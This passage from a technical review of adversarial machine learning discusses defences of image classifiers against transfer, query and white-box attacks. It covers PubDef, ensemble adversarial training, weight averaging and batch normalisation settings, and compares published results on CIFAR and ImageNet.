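Sitawarin and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights of every public model for the same task and can run any known attack on them. They call this a transfer attack with public models (TAPM). The attacker does not know the target's weights or training data, cannot train or fine-tune a network, and cannot run a query attack, but may submit one or more finished images. The ban on training is the largest difference from the threat model of Tramèr and colleagues, in which the attacker could train a surrogate using the target's own procedure.

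These restrictions depend on conditions outside the model. The owner must keep the weights secret. To hinder query attacks, the owner can return only the predicted label, limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious query sequences. The ban on training depends on either the lack of a suitable public training set or training costing the attacker more than a successful attack is worth. According to Sitawarin and colleagues, the assumptions suit authentication and malware detection, where a single failed attempt can expose the attacker.

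The *PubDef* conference slides compare the protections to slices of Swiss cheese. Secrecy stops white-box attacks, detection and randomness stop query attacks, and PubDef stops the transfer attacks that get past the other two.

### One model for each attack, or one for all

An attacker with *s* public models and *a* attack algorithms can choose from *s*·*a* attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues treat the contest between attacker and developer as a zero-sum game in which the developer's payoff is accuracy on the attacked images.

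In a simple version of the game, the developer trains a separate model against each attack and picks one of them, possibly at random, to classify each input. Suppose there are two attacks, and each model classifies 90% of images correctly under the attack it trained on and 50% under the other. If the developer always uses the same model, the attacker picks the other attack and accuracy is 50%. Choosing between the models at random with equal probability raises accuracy to 70%, whatever the attacker does. Sitawarin and colleagues solved this game for PGD on four public models, with four defending models, and found an accuracy of 73.0% when both sides play optimally.

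The developer does much better by training one model on all four attacks, weighted equally. Its accuracies against them were 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%, so accuracy was at least 90.4% whichever of the four the attacker chose. Because a single network could learn to resist all four attacks, the developer no longer had to guess which one the attacker would use. Equal weighting may not be optimal, however. The minimax theorem behind the first solution no longer applies once the developer can choose any network weights, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the equilibrium.

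The training objective is

min over θ of E [ L(f_θ(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ L(f_θ(x_adv,i), y) ]

where f_θ is the classifier, x_adv,i is the example from attack i, and πᵢ is the weight on that attack. In the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, the perturbation is the solution of a maximisation that involves θ. Here x_adv,i is a fixed image, and training only has to fit it.

Sitawarin and colleagues tried several ways of weighting the attacks. The simplest draws one attack at random for each training step. It gave 88.6% accuracy under the worst transfer attack on CIFAR-10, but only 58.6% on ImageNet, where training on all attacks at once gave 62.3% and giving more weight to attacks with a high loss gave 63.0%. A fourth variant tries every stored attack on the current model and trains on the most harmful one. This couples the choice of example to the model, although the perturbations stay fixed.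 It did slightly worse than random choice on CIFAR-10 (87.0%) and ImageNet (57.3%), and about the same on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Choosing among a few fixed perturbations evidently works much less well than searching the whole budget.

Computing the examples in advance also saves time. If one epoch of ordinary adversarial training takes time T, generating the PubDef examples takes about 16T, and each epoch of training with randomly drawn attacks takes 0.2T. Generating the examples and training for fifty epochs therefore takes about 26T, compared with 50T for coupled training. Training a second model on the same examples takes another 10T.

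### Choosing the public models

Training against every public model would be expensive, so Sitawarin and colleagues looked for a small varied set. They found that the way a source model had been trained mattered most, and they sorted the public models into four groups:

- ordinary training
- adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel
- adversarial training with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length
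- training to withstand corruptions such as noise and blur

The developer starts with one model from each group, taking the most robust one where the group has a measure of robustness and an arbitrary one from the ordinary group. After training, the developer tests the classifier against attacks from all the public models. If another model in a group produces more harmful attacks than the chosen one, the developer uses that model instead. Sitawarin and colleagues replaced no models on CIFAR-10 and one each on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They had only three groups for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because they found almost no public models trained with a Euclidean limit on those data sets.

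The choice of models matters a great deal on CIFAR-10. Choosing one model at random from each group lowered average accuracy under the worst attack from 88.6% to 77.3%, and choosing the groups at random as well lowered it to 62.9%. Expanding a well-chosen set from 4 models to 8, 12 or 24 raised accuracy under attack by about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MAPE*, measure the variety of source models by their outputs instead of their training. They train a purifier on adversarial examples from one source model at a time, switching models after each batch. Models whose output scores differ more from the current source's are more likely to be chosen next, and a second factor regulates how often each model is used. They report average defence rates above 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and above 71.5% on Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet,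 with a ResNet-34 as the protected classifier. When all the training examples came from that classifier, the purifier protected it much less well against attacks from other surrogates.

### Results against transfer attacks

Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef with 11 attack algorithms on 24 public models, half of them ordinary and half trained for some kind of robustness. The developer had used three or four of the resulting 264 attacks in training. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under the most successful of the 264. The coupled model is the most robust model on RobustBench with PubDef's architecture, which is a WideResNet-34-10 for the CIFAR sets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

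| Data set | Undefended, clean | Coupled, clean | PubDef, clean | Coupled, worst transfer attack | PubDef, worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.3% | 96.1% | 68.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 68.8% | 76.2% | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 63.0% | 78.6% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

On CIFAR-10, PubDef is more accurate under its worst transfer attack than the coupled model is without any attack. PubDef leads by 19.8 points under attack, and its higher clean accuracy accounts for 10.8 of them. The other nine come from its greater resistance to the attacks, which lower PubDef's accuracy by 7.5 points and the coupled model's by 16.5. PubDef also did better than two ensemble defences designed against transfer attacks. When combined with adversarial training, DVERGE, whose members train on one another's examples, had 59.6% accuracy under transfer attack, and TRS,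 which trains its members to have dissimilar gradients, had 66.7%.

PubDef's leads on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet may be exaggerated. For both data sets, the list of 24 public models appears to include the coupled baseline. Sitawarin and colleagues define the target as outside the public set, but if they did not remove that source when testing the baseline, one of the "transfer" attacks was a white-box attack on it. The ImageNet figure looks like a white-box result, since the coupled ResNet-50 kept 36.2% accuracy and the standard adversarially trained ResNet-50 on RobustBench keeps 34.96% under white-box AutoAttack. The attack lowered the baseline's accuracy by 26.8 points, whereas in tests by Fenaux and colleagues, transfer from a defended surrogate lowered the accuracy of defended ImageNet models by about four points on average. The CIFAR-10 baseline is not on the list of sources, and its loss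 of 16.5 points is close to the 17.19 that Fenaux and colleagues measured for their best attack from a defended surrogate.

This does not affect PubDef's own figures. On ImageNet, PubDef's accuracy under attack is 63.0%, the same as the baseline's clean accuracy, so the baseline could at best match it. On CIFAR-100, a fairer test could shrink or even reverse PubDef's lead, because the baseline's clean accuracy is 18 points higher than PubDef's accuracy under attack. PubDef did beat the combination of TRS and adversarial training on CIFAR-100, by 50.8% to 39.1%.

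### Why clean accuracy survives

Coupled training has to make the model classify correctly everywhere within the perturbation budget, because the attack searches that whole region again whenever the weights change. PubDef only has to make the model classify correctly at a finite number of points around each image. On CIFAR-10, the 264 attacks on an image span at most 264 of its 3,072 dimensions, and training uses only four of these attacks. The model can stay sensitive in all other directions, including those that help it tell clean images apart.

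In the linear classifier from earlier, coupled training penalises every feature the classifier uses, however useful it is on clean images. Training against four fixed surrogates penalises only four sums of the weights, in which positive and negative terms can cancel. The classifier can therefore resist all four perturbations and still rely heavily on its best features.

PubDef lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.3 on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on ImageNet, compared with 11.0, 12.7 and 17.4 for the coupled models. Wang and Yu's comparison on CIFAR-10 had a similar result. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* that adversarial training with even a small perturbation budget of 2/255 lowers a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 64%.

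These losses are partly due to the architecture. The defended models that Fenaux and colleagues collected average 87.72% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.02% for the undefended ones. On ImageNet the averages are 71.66% and 75.78%. These gaps of about six and four points come from different collections of networks, so they don't isolate the accuracy lost to training, but they suggest that a developer who can choose any network can do better than the baselines in the PubDef tests. The adversarially trained Swin-L on RobustBench has 59.56% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box AutoAttack, not far below the accuracy of PubDef's ResNet-50 under transfer attacks alone. Sitawarin and colleagues matched architectures to isolate the effect of training, but someone choosing a defence would also have to consider the larger coupled model.

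### Attacks that PubDef did not train on

PubDef's worst-case accuracy against the attacks used in training was 90.3% on CIFAR-10, 52.6% on CIFAR-100 and 70.6% on ImageNet. Including all the other attacks lowered it by only 1.7, 1.8 and 7.6 points. The most harmful attack on ImageNet combined momentum with several image transformations and came from an ordinary ResNet-50, the same architecture as the target. However, the unseen models were not completely held out, because the developer had tested attacks from them when deciding whether to replace a source model.

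Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that PubDef generalises because transferred perturbations occupy a small part of the allowed region, so a few examples can cover it. On CIFAR-10, perturbations from different attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 within the group trained with a pixel limit and 0.24 within the group trained with a Euclidean limit. For three randomly chosen images, about 15 dimensions captured 90% of the variation within each group.

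That is small compared with 3,072, but each group had only four source models and so at most 44 perturbations per image, which cannot span more than 44 dimensions. The explanation also doesn't fit ordinary source models. PubDef resisted their perturbations well, even though those perturbations had an average similarity of only 0.04.

Leaving out a whole group of sources gives a harder test of generalisation:

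| Source groups used in training, CIFAR-10 | Clean | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| Without ordinary models | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| Without the pixel-limit group | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| Without the Euclidean-limit group | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| Without the corruption group | 94.9% | 56.9% |

In each case the most harmful attack came from the missing group. Protection carried over between groups in only one direction. A PubDef model trained against a single corruption-robust source kept over 80% accuracy against attacks from ordinary models, and one trained against a single Euclidean-limit source kept over 80% against the pixel-limit group. Training against a pixel-limit source gave little protection against the Euclidean-limit group. Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that some groups' examples behave like subsets of others'. A deployed model is at risk if someone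 publishes a network trained in a new way whose examples lie outside the groups the developer knew.

The threat model also allows an attacker to combine public models. Sitawarin and colleagues built three ensembles of four source models and ran all 11 algorithms on them. The strongest of these 33 attacks left 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than the strongest single-model attack did. This is surprising because combining surrogates usually makes adversarial examples transfer better. Sitawarin and colleagues left more elaborate ensemble attacks to future work.

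Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* that a larger collection of public models can strengthen an attack. Their attack draws four models at random from a pool of 20 at every step, so it uses the whole pool with only the computation needed for four. They tested it on eight ImageNet targets, including two of the ensemble-trained models of Tramèr and colleagues, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the success rates of the momentum attack.

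| Surrogates | Inception v3, three fixed networks in training | Inception ResNet v2, two fixed networks | Average of all eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same four at every step | 78.3% | 69.1% | 72.6% |
| Four drawn from 20 at every step | 93.6% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| All 20 at every step | 97.2% | 95.2% | 93.2% |

In 2017, Dong and colleagues' momentum attack used six surrogates and succeeded on 40.3% and 23.3% of images against the same two defences. The attacker in the new experiment trains no models and sends no queries, so the attack falls within PubDef's threat model.

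PubDef was not among the eight targets, and it might do better than the older models, which were trained on single-step examples from two or three ordinary networks. The perturbation budget is also four times RobustBench's for ImageNet. Another reason for caution is that *TransferBench*, a benchmark for attacks that combine surrogates with a few queries, criticises earlier tests of such attacks as too optimistic because they neglected robust targets and the choice of surrogates. Still, three ensembles of four models are a weak test of a defence meant to withstand attacks from public models.

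### White-box and query attacks

With enough steps, white-box PGD reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues expected this. It also follows from the argument about clean accuracy, because the training does not discourage weaknesses that the public models don't have.

A query attacker can find those weaknesses without seeing the weights. The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under Square, a score-based attack. In some rows, the model's owner adds random noise to each input, which makes it harder for the attacker to tell whether a change has helped.

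| Training | Standard deviation of noise | Clean | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| None | 0.01 | 92.0% | 71.0% | 53.2% |
| None | 0.02 | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Coupled | 0 | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Coupled | 0.01 | 85.2% | 80.7% | 76.5% |
| Coupled | 0.02 | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | 0 | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef | 0.01 | 92.6% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
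| PubDef | 0.02 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

Without noise, 1,000 queries almost defeat PubDef but leave the coupled model with 67.3% accuracy. On ImageNet, PubDef's accuracy is 32.3% and the coupled model's is 57.6%. On CIFAR-100, PubDef's accuracy is 0.3%, slightly lower than the undefended network's. On CIFAR-10, PubDef is also less robust than the coupled model to attacks that use only the predicted label. With 1,000 queries, the HopSkipJump attack found perturbations averaging about 12/255 for PubDef and 39/255 for the coupled model.

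With added noise, PubDef matches coupled training under Square but loses much of its advantage in clean accuracy. At the higher noise level, PubDef's clean accuracy falls from 96.1% to 88.9%, while the coupled model loses only 0.3 points, so PubDef's lead shrinks from 10.8 points to 3.9. A developer who needs protection against query attacks should therefore compare the noisy versions of both models. An attacker could cancel some of the noise by averaging the answers to repeated queries, but the extra queries would give the model's owner more chance to notice. In their slides, Sitawarin and colleagues list better protection against sophisticated query attacks as future work.

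A defence can resist transfer attacks without training on any adversarial examples, so transfer robustness can have little to do with white-box robustness. Yu and colleagues train a network to guess at random on a clean image x and to answer correctly on x + τ, where the trigger τ is the same pattern for every image. At inference, the owner adds τ automatically. The loss rises steeply in the direction −τ, but nothing makes a surrogate's gradients point that way, so transferred perturbations miss it. Larger triggers made the network more robust to transfer but slightly reduced clean accuracy, and learning the trigger together with the weights improved this trade-off. However, an attacker who knows τ can subtract it if it fits within the perturbation budget, which returns the network to random guessing.

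### Is white-box robustness the right aim?

Sitawarin and colleagues argue that research on adversarial training has focused on unrealistically powerful attackers, and that developers won't deploy the resulting models because they lose too much clean accuracy. In *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), a summary of the work, they concede that TAPM is a weaker threat model than the usual ones. They justify it by arguing that attacks from public models require the fewest resources, and so are likely to become the most common, and that no protection outside the model can stop them.

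The main objection to PubDef is that it depends on keeping the model's weights secret. Sitawarin and colleagues list this first among its limitations and point out that attackers have extracted models from products in users' hands. In their Swiss-cheese picture of defenses, each slice stops a different kind of attack, so no slice backs up another. If the weights leak, PubDef offers no protection, whereas a coupled model keeps its white-box accuracy. Fenaux and colleagues' results showed that concealing only whether a model is defended is no substitute for keeping its weights secret.

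The assumption that attackers cannot train a surrogate is also open to doubt. Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker train surrogates because the data are typically public. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a well-funded attacker could assemble a training set, label it by hand or with the target's answers, and possibly get past PubDef. Because public CIFAR-100 models were hard to find, they trained four of the 24 source models themselves, at most one of which can have supplied training examples for PubDef. The results are somewhat reassuring, since PubDef kept at least 50.8% accuracy against attacks from all four. However, these were ordinary networks, and Sitawarin and colleagues did not test an imitation trained on PubDef's answers or a second copy of PubDef trained on the same public models. Either should share more of PubDef's weaknesses, as the robust copies in Mądry and colleagues'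 experiments did with their target.

Results from earlier defences give little reason to expect good protection against stronger black-box attackers. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports tests of nine defences against adaptive black-box attacks, which take the defence into account. On each of two data sets, seven of the nine improved accuracy by less than 25%.

Sitawarin and colleagues reply that PubDef is for developers who can accept only a minimal loss of clean accuracy. These developers would otherwise deploy an undefended model, which also fails against white-box attacks, and PubDef adds resistance to transfer attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. The reply is weaker for developers who could use a large coupled model or whose model runs on users' devices.

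The two approaches also differ in how long their test results stay valid. Accuracy under a strong white-box attack is a reasonable estimate of accuracy under the worst possible attack within the budget, whichever surrogates appear later. PubDef's 88.6% is its accuracy under the strongest of 264 attacks available in 2023, so its owner has to retest it as new models and attacks are published, and retrain it when attacks from a new group of models succeed.

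## Ensembles: attacking each member or the whole

A developer using PubDef chooses to attack models other than the deployed one. The ensemble adversarial training of 2017 deploys a single network, but a developer who deploys a whole ensemble cannot avoid some decoupling. An example optimised against one member is rarely the worst one for the ensemble, and an example optimised against the ensemble is rarely the worst one for a given member.

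### The dilemma of decoupling

Hwang and colleagues consider an ensemble E that averages the outputs of l members:

E(x) = (1/l) Σᵢ mᵢ(θᵢ, x)

The developer faces a choice that Hwang and colleagues call the dilemma of decoupling. One option is to train each member on examples computed against that member, but these examples are decoupled from E, the model that a white-box attacker will face. The other is to train all members on examples computed against E. These are decoupled from every member, so Hwang and colleagues expect the members to become weaker. They also expect the members to become more alike, because members trained on the same examples keep the same weaknesses, and an ensemble gains little from averaging networks that make the same errors.

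An ensemble of two linear members with two features shows how far the examples can differ. Member A has weights (2, −1) and member B has weights (−1, 2), so the ensemble has weights (0.5, 0.5). As in the earlier linear example, a positive score is correct and the attacker may change each feature by 0.1.

| Example computed on | Effect on A's score | Effect on B's score | Effect on the ensemble's score |
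|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| B | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| The ensemble | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The members' own examples do nothing to the ensemble, and the ensemble's example does each member only a third of the possible damage.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that an ensemble trained on its members' examples will be vulnerable to white-box attacks. That is too strong. Suppose the members' outputs are probabilities and the loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Then

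max over δ of L(E(x + δ), y) ≤ (1/l) Σᵢ max over δ of L(mᵢ(x + δ), y)

For any single perturbation, the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average of the members' losses, because the logarithm is concave. Letting the attacker choose a separate perturbation for each member cannot lower that average. An ensemble of individually robust members therefore has a low worst-case loss. However, training the members separately is wasteful because it makes them resist perturbations that would not have harmed the ensemble. The bound does not apply to PubDef, whose source models take no part in inference.

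The linear example also casts doubt on part of the argument against joint training. Training on the ensemble's adversarial example penalises only the sum of each member's weights, so A could move to (5, −4) and B to (−4, 5) without changing the penalty. An attacker could then shift each member's score by 0.9 instead of 0.3, and the members would be much weaker. But the ensemble would still have weights (0.5, 0.5), so it would be exactly as robust as before, and the members would be less alike.

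### Separate and joint training compared

Hwang and colleagues base their case for coupling partly on the ImageNet results of Tramèr and colleagues, where white-box error rose as the share of coupled examples fell. This is weak support, because much of the rise came from gradient masking fading. Their better evidence comes from *Strength in Numbers*, in which Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 both ways.

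Each member was a WideResNet-28-10, a network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width. For the joint version, Grefenstette and colleagues ran a seven-step attack on the averaged prediction of two such networks and updated both to lower the loss of that average, on equal parts clean and attacked images. For the separate version, they trained two networks independently, each on its own examples, and averaged their predictions only at test time. To control for the ensemble's larger size, they also trained a single network of width 15, which has about as many parameters as two networks of width 10.

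The table gives accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The white-box column shows the lower accuracy from two 500-step attacks. For the transfer column, the attacker used PGD on two undefended networks.

| Model | Clean | Transferred | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 84% | 81% | 44% |
| One wider network | 85% | 84% | 47% |
| Two networks, trained separately | not reported | not reported | 47% |
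| Two networks, trained jointly | 87% | 85% | 52% |

Separate training gained three points over a single network, as expected from the inequality, but a wider network gained at least as much. Joint training gained another five points. It also gave the best clean accuracy and the best accuracy on transferred examples, so this experiment shows no trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. However, the transfer test was easy. Its surrogates had no adversarial training, and its examples lowered the defended models' accuracy by only one to three points.

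The long attacks mattered. An ensemble of two undefended networks kept 38% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 2% under 500.

Grefenstette and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from adversarially training the ensemble as if it were one model. Their comparison supports this, since the two ensembles have the same structure and number of parameters. But joint training changes two things at once, so the comparison does not show that coupling produced the advantage. Joint training moves the attack from the members to the whole ensemble, and it replaces the members' separate losses with the loss of their averaged output, so a member no longer has to be right when its partner is. A developer could separate these effects by attacking the whole ensemble while still training each member on its own loss.

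The members of a jointly trained ensemble are weak. Grefenstette and colleagues attacked each of the four members of their best ensemble separately. The members classified between 49.0% and 79.1% of clean images correctly, and between 23.7% and 43.9% under attack. The whole ensemble reached 87.6% and 49.7%. Decoupled attacks can hardly explain why one member misclassifies about half of the clean images, so the joint loss is probably a large part of the reason. The members don't seem to have become alike, since the ensemble could beat its best member by more than eight points on clean images only if they made different mistakes. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each member is more confident on the images where it is robust, and so has more influence on the average for those images, but they did not test this.

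### Sharing out the ensemble's examples

A developer can also attack the whole ensemble and give each resulting example to only one member. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) does this with eight small networks. Its method, iGAT, ranks the members by the probability they give to the correct class. It then picks one at random, with odds that halve at each rank, so the best member receives about half of the examples and the next a quarter. When the ensemble errs, a further penalty lowers the confidence of the most confident wrong answer from any member.

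Deng and Mu had a theoretical reason to favour the stronger members. They proved that averaging two networks lowers the error on pairs of similar images from different classes, but the proof requires each network to perform acceptably on such pairs by itself. Training a member on examples that it can nearly handle should help it meet this requirement.

They applied iGAT to ensembles already trained with other methods, including ADP, which encourages the members to make different predictions. For the ADP ensemble on CIFAR-10, they then varied only the rule for assigning examples to members. Accuracy under PGD was 41.31% when the rule favoured the weakest members, 42.60% with random assignment, 44.21% when the best member always got the example, and 46.25% with the halving odds. Every version used examples coupled to the whole ensemble, so the five-point spread comes from which examples each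 member trained on. This is the most direct support here for Hwang and colleagues' concern about the members.

The full method raised accuracy over ADP alone, from 35.53% to 40.36% under AutoAttack and from 52.93% to 58.90% under SignHunter, a query attack. Some of that gain may come from additional training on PGD examples. The other three ensembles that Deng and Mu modified gained less than two points under AutoAttack, and one lost 1.8 points under SignHunter.

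### Averaging weights instead of predictions

Hwang and colleagues tried to escape the dilemma by building the ensemble from successive states of one network. Their method adapts stochastic weight averaging, a technique from ordinary training. It computes

θ_avg = (1/Mk) Σ θⁱ

over the weights θⁱ after each of the latest Mk updates, where k is the number of updates in an epoch and M is the number of epochs in the window. With M = 4 and k = 391, as on CIFAR-10, the average covers 1,564 states. At the end of every epoch, the averaged weights replace the current ones and training continues from there. The developer deploys one network, so inference costs no more than usual.

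One network with averaged weights can stand in for an ensemble because the states lie close together. To first order,

m(θⁱ, x) ≈ m(θ_avg, x) + ∇_θ m(θ_avg, x) · (θⁱ − θ_avg)

Averaging both sides over all the states makes the last term vanish, because deviations from an average add up to zero. The averaged prediction is then approximately the prediction of the averaged weights, with an error that grows with the square of the deviations. For example, if a model has a single weight θ and outputs θ², the states 0.9 and 1.1 give an average output of 1.01, while their average weight gives an output of 1.00. For states 0 and 2, these values are 2 and 1. Independently trained networks usually have weights that are far apart, so a developer cannot merge them this way.

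The same closeness limits the decoupling. Each batch of examples is coupled to the current weights, which are a member of the ensemble, and the first batch of an epoch is also coupled to the ensemble. The current weights then drift away from the ensemble for 391 updates until the next restart. Hwang and colleagues argue from the method's design that this mismatch is no greater than in ordinary training, but they do not measure the drift. It may be larger than in their baseline because they used four times its learning rate.

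Close states also make the ensemble less diverse. The original technique spreads the states out with a learning rate that rises and falls, but this made the models worse, so Hwang and colleagues varied the data instead. After each epoch, they attacked the training set with the averaged model and tripled the chance that a misclassified image would enter the next epoch's sample.

| Data set and network | Clean, PGD training | Clean, their method | 20-step PGD, PGD training | 20-step PGD, their method |
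|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 82.91% | 83.85% | 52.76% | 58.23% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.01% | 87.98% | 56.23% | 60.57% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | 51.17% | 55.08% | 25.64% | 28.27% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 57.77% | 59.84% | 28.62% | 31.07% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 5.5 points on the smaller network and 4.3 on the larger, and clean accuracy rose too. Hwang and colleagues compared their WideResNet's result with the 52% that Grefenstette and colleagues got from a four-member ensemble of the same architecture. But Hwang and colleagues' plain PGD baseline, a single network, already reached 56.23%, so differences in training and testing between the two studies outweigh whatever the ensemble contributed.

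### Where the gain comes from

Resampling hard images accounts for nearly half of the improvement. Under 10-step PGD, the smaller network had 53.01% accuracy after plain PGD training. Weight averaging and the higher learning rate together added 3.1 points, bringing accuracy to 56.08%, and resampling added another 2.5, bringing it to 58.56%. Drawing the images at random, with replacement, lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Less computationally intensive ways of finding the hard images still gained between one and two points.

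Hwang and colleagues present the claim about coupling as a conjecture and don't test it, since none of their experiments changes the attacked weights while holding everything else fixed. The obvious test would keep the averaging, learning rate and data the same, and compute the adversarial examples on the averaged weights in one run and on the current weights in another. The paper also reports no transfer attacks, so its results cannot show whether the method moves white-box and black-box robustness in the same direction.

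The white-box figures date from before researchers routinely used AutoAttack. Hwang and colleagues ran PGD for 1,000 steps, which lowered the smaller network's accuracy only from 58.56% to 58.13%, so the attack appears to have had enough steps. But running one attack for more steps does not replace testing with different attacks. In *MEAT*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested GAIRAT, a method that gives some adversarial examples more weight in the loss. On CIFAR-10, it was almost nine points more accurate than plain PGD training under 20-step PGD, but two points less accurate under AutoAttack. Hwang and colleagues' resampling triples the frequency of misclassified images, which also reweights the loss, so the 2.5 points it contributed to their gain most need testing with other attacks.

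### Weight averaging in later adversarial training

Weight averaging itself has held up under AutoAttack, though in a simpler form than Hwang and colleagues proposed. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and after each update sets

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

with a decay rate τ slightly below 1. The recent weights count most and the influence of older ones fades. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.41 points, or by 0.73 when the training set included extra unlabelled images. The averaged model also kept its peak accuracy for about 25 epochs, which made the moment of stopping less critical. Combined with a larger network and other changes, the method reached 57.20% under AutoAttack without extra data, compared with 53.74% for the best earlier result.

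The two forms average over nearly the same stretch of training. The decay rate in the 2020 study was 0.995 per 1,024 images, which gives an effective span of about 200,000 images, or four passes through CIFAR-10. Hwang and colleagues' window has the same length, and their pseudocode computes an exponential average once the window is full. The main difference is that they restart from the average. *Uncovering the Limits* and *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) describe the simpler form, in which the developer trains θ and switches to θ′ only for evaluation. This implies that the training attack uses the current weights and never the deployed ones, and that no step brings the two sets of weights back together. Such models still set records under white-box attacks, so robustness evidently does not require examples coupled to the exact weights used at inference.

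Averaging seems to help mainly against robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images falls after the first drop in the learning rate while accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Hu and colleagues compared several ways of combining a network's past weights, using a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. SEAT gives recent weights more influence than their version of plain averaging does. Their own method, MEAT, takes the median of each weight instead of the mean, so a few extreme values have no effect.

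| Method | AutoAttack accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 45.62% | 41.99% |
| Weight averaging | 52.79% | 49.88% |
| SEAT | 54.82% | 47.95% |
| MEAT | 55.20% | 54.26% |

SEAT's average stays closest to the weights that the attack uses late in training, yet it loses the most accuracy by the end. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in those late weights. If coupling were the main benefit of staying close to the current weights, SEAT should have lost less accuracy. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* also found that overfitting increasingly affects an exponential average after the learning rate drops. According to *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), how well averaging protects against overfitting may depend strongly on the decay rate and on when averaging begins.

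The seven-point gain in this table probably overstates the benefit of plain averaging. Pang, Yang and colleagues reached 52.19% under AutoAttack with the same architecture and ordinary PGD training in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), only 0.6 points below Hu and colleagues' averaged model.

Weight averaging cannot make up for poor adversarial examples. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) reports that it does not prevent catastrophic overfitting in single-step training. The paper's method compares the model's accuracy on adversarial examples with its accuracy on clean images to assess the quality of the examples, and adjusts the decay rate of the average to match. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) leaves an update out of the average when its examples were weak. The weak examples are coupled to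 the current weights and only slightly decoupled from the average, but FGSM has failed to find perturbations that harm either model.

### Batch normalisation during the attack

Even with identical weights, the attacked model can differ from the deployed one. Batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch in training mode, but uses running averages stored during training in evaluation mode, which is the mode the deployed model runs in. A developer who computes adversarial examples in training mode therefore attacks a slightly different function from the one an attacker will face.

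According to Pang and colleagues, Mądry and colleagues attacked in training mode, while TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, used evaluation mode. Hwang and colleagues also attacked in evaluation mode, so they had to recompute the stored statistics each time they averaged the weights. Clean images worked about as well for this as adversarial ones.

Pang and colleagues trained six architectures on CIFAR-10 with PGD in both modes, at a budget of 8/255:

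| Architecture | Clean, training mode | Clean, evaluation mode | AutoAttack, training mode | AutoAttack, evaluation mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52% | 83.48% | 48.51% | 48.75% |
| SENet-18 | 82.20% | 84.11% | 48.72% | 48.95% |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.38% | 86.33% | 51.58% | 51.24% |
| GoogleNet | 83.97% | 85.26% | 48.73% | 48.83% |
| DPN26 | 83.67% | 84.56% | 48.50% | 48.30% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 86.07% | 87.38% | 52.19% | 51.93% |

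Attacking the network in evaluation mode, as it is deployed, raised clean accuracy on every architecture by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose on three architectures and fell on three, by at most 0.34 points. If exact coupling were crucial to white-box robustness, evaluation mode should have had an advantage under AutoAttack.

The mode changes the network's stored running averages as well as the coupling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coupling. In training mode, every intermediate step of PGD updates these averages, and the deployed model then normalises its inputs with statistics from half-finished adversarial examples. Pang and colleagues recommend evaluation mode for this reason, and the same effect may explain the gain in clean accuracy.

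Other settings matter far more. On the WideResNet, lowering the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ cut AutoAttack accuracy from 52.19% to 46.43%, about 22 times the effect of the normalisation mode. Earlier papers had used both values, so when their published results are compared, the difference in weight decay could easily hide an effect of mild decoupling or be mistaken for one.

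## Ensemble members trained on one another's adversarial examples

A developer can also compute each member's training examples on the other members, instead of on that member or the whole ensemble. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds a training method on this idea. The method is meant to make the members' weaknesses differ rather than remove them, so that an adversarial example computed on a surrogate fools too few members to change the averaged answer.

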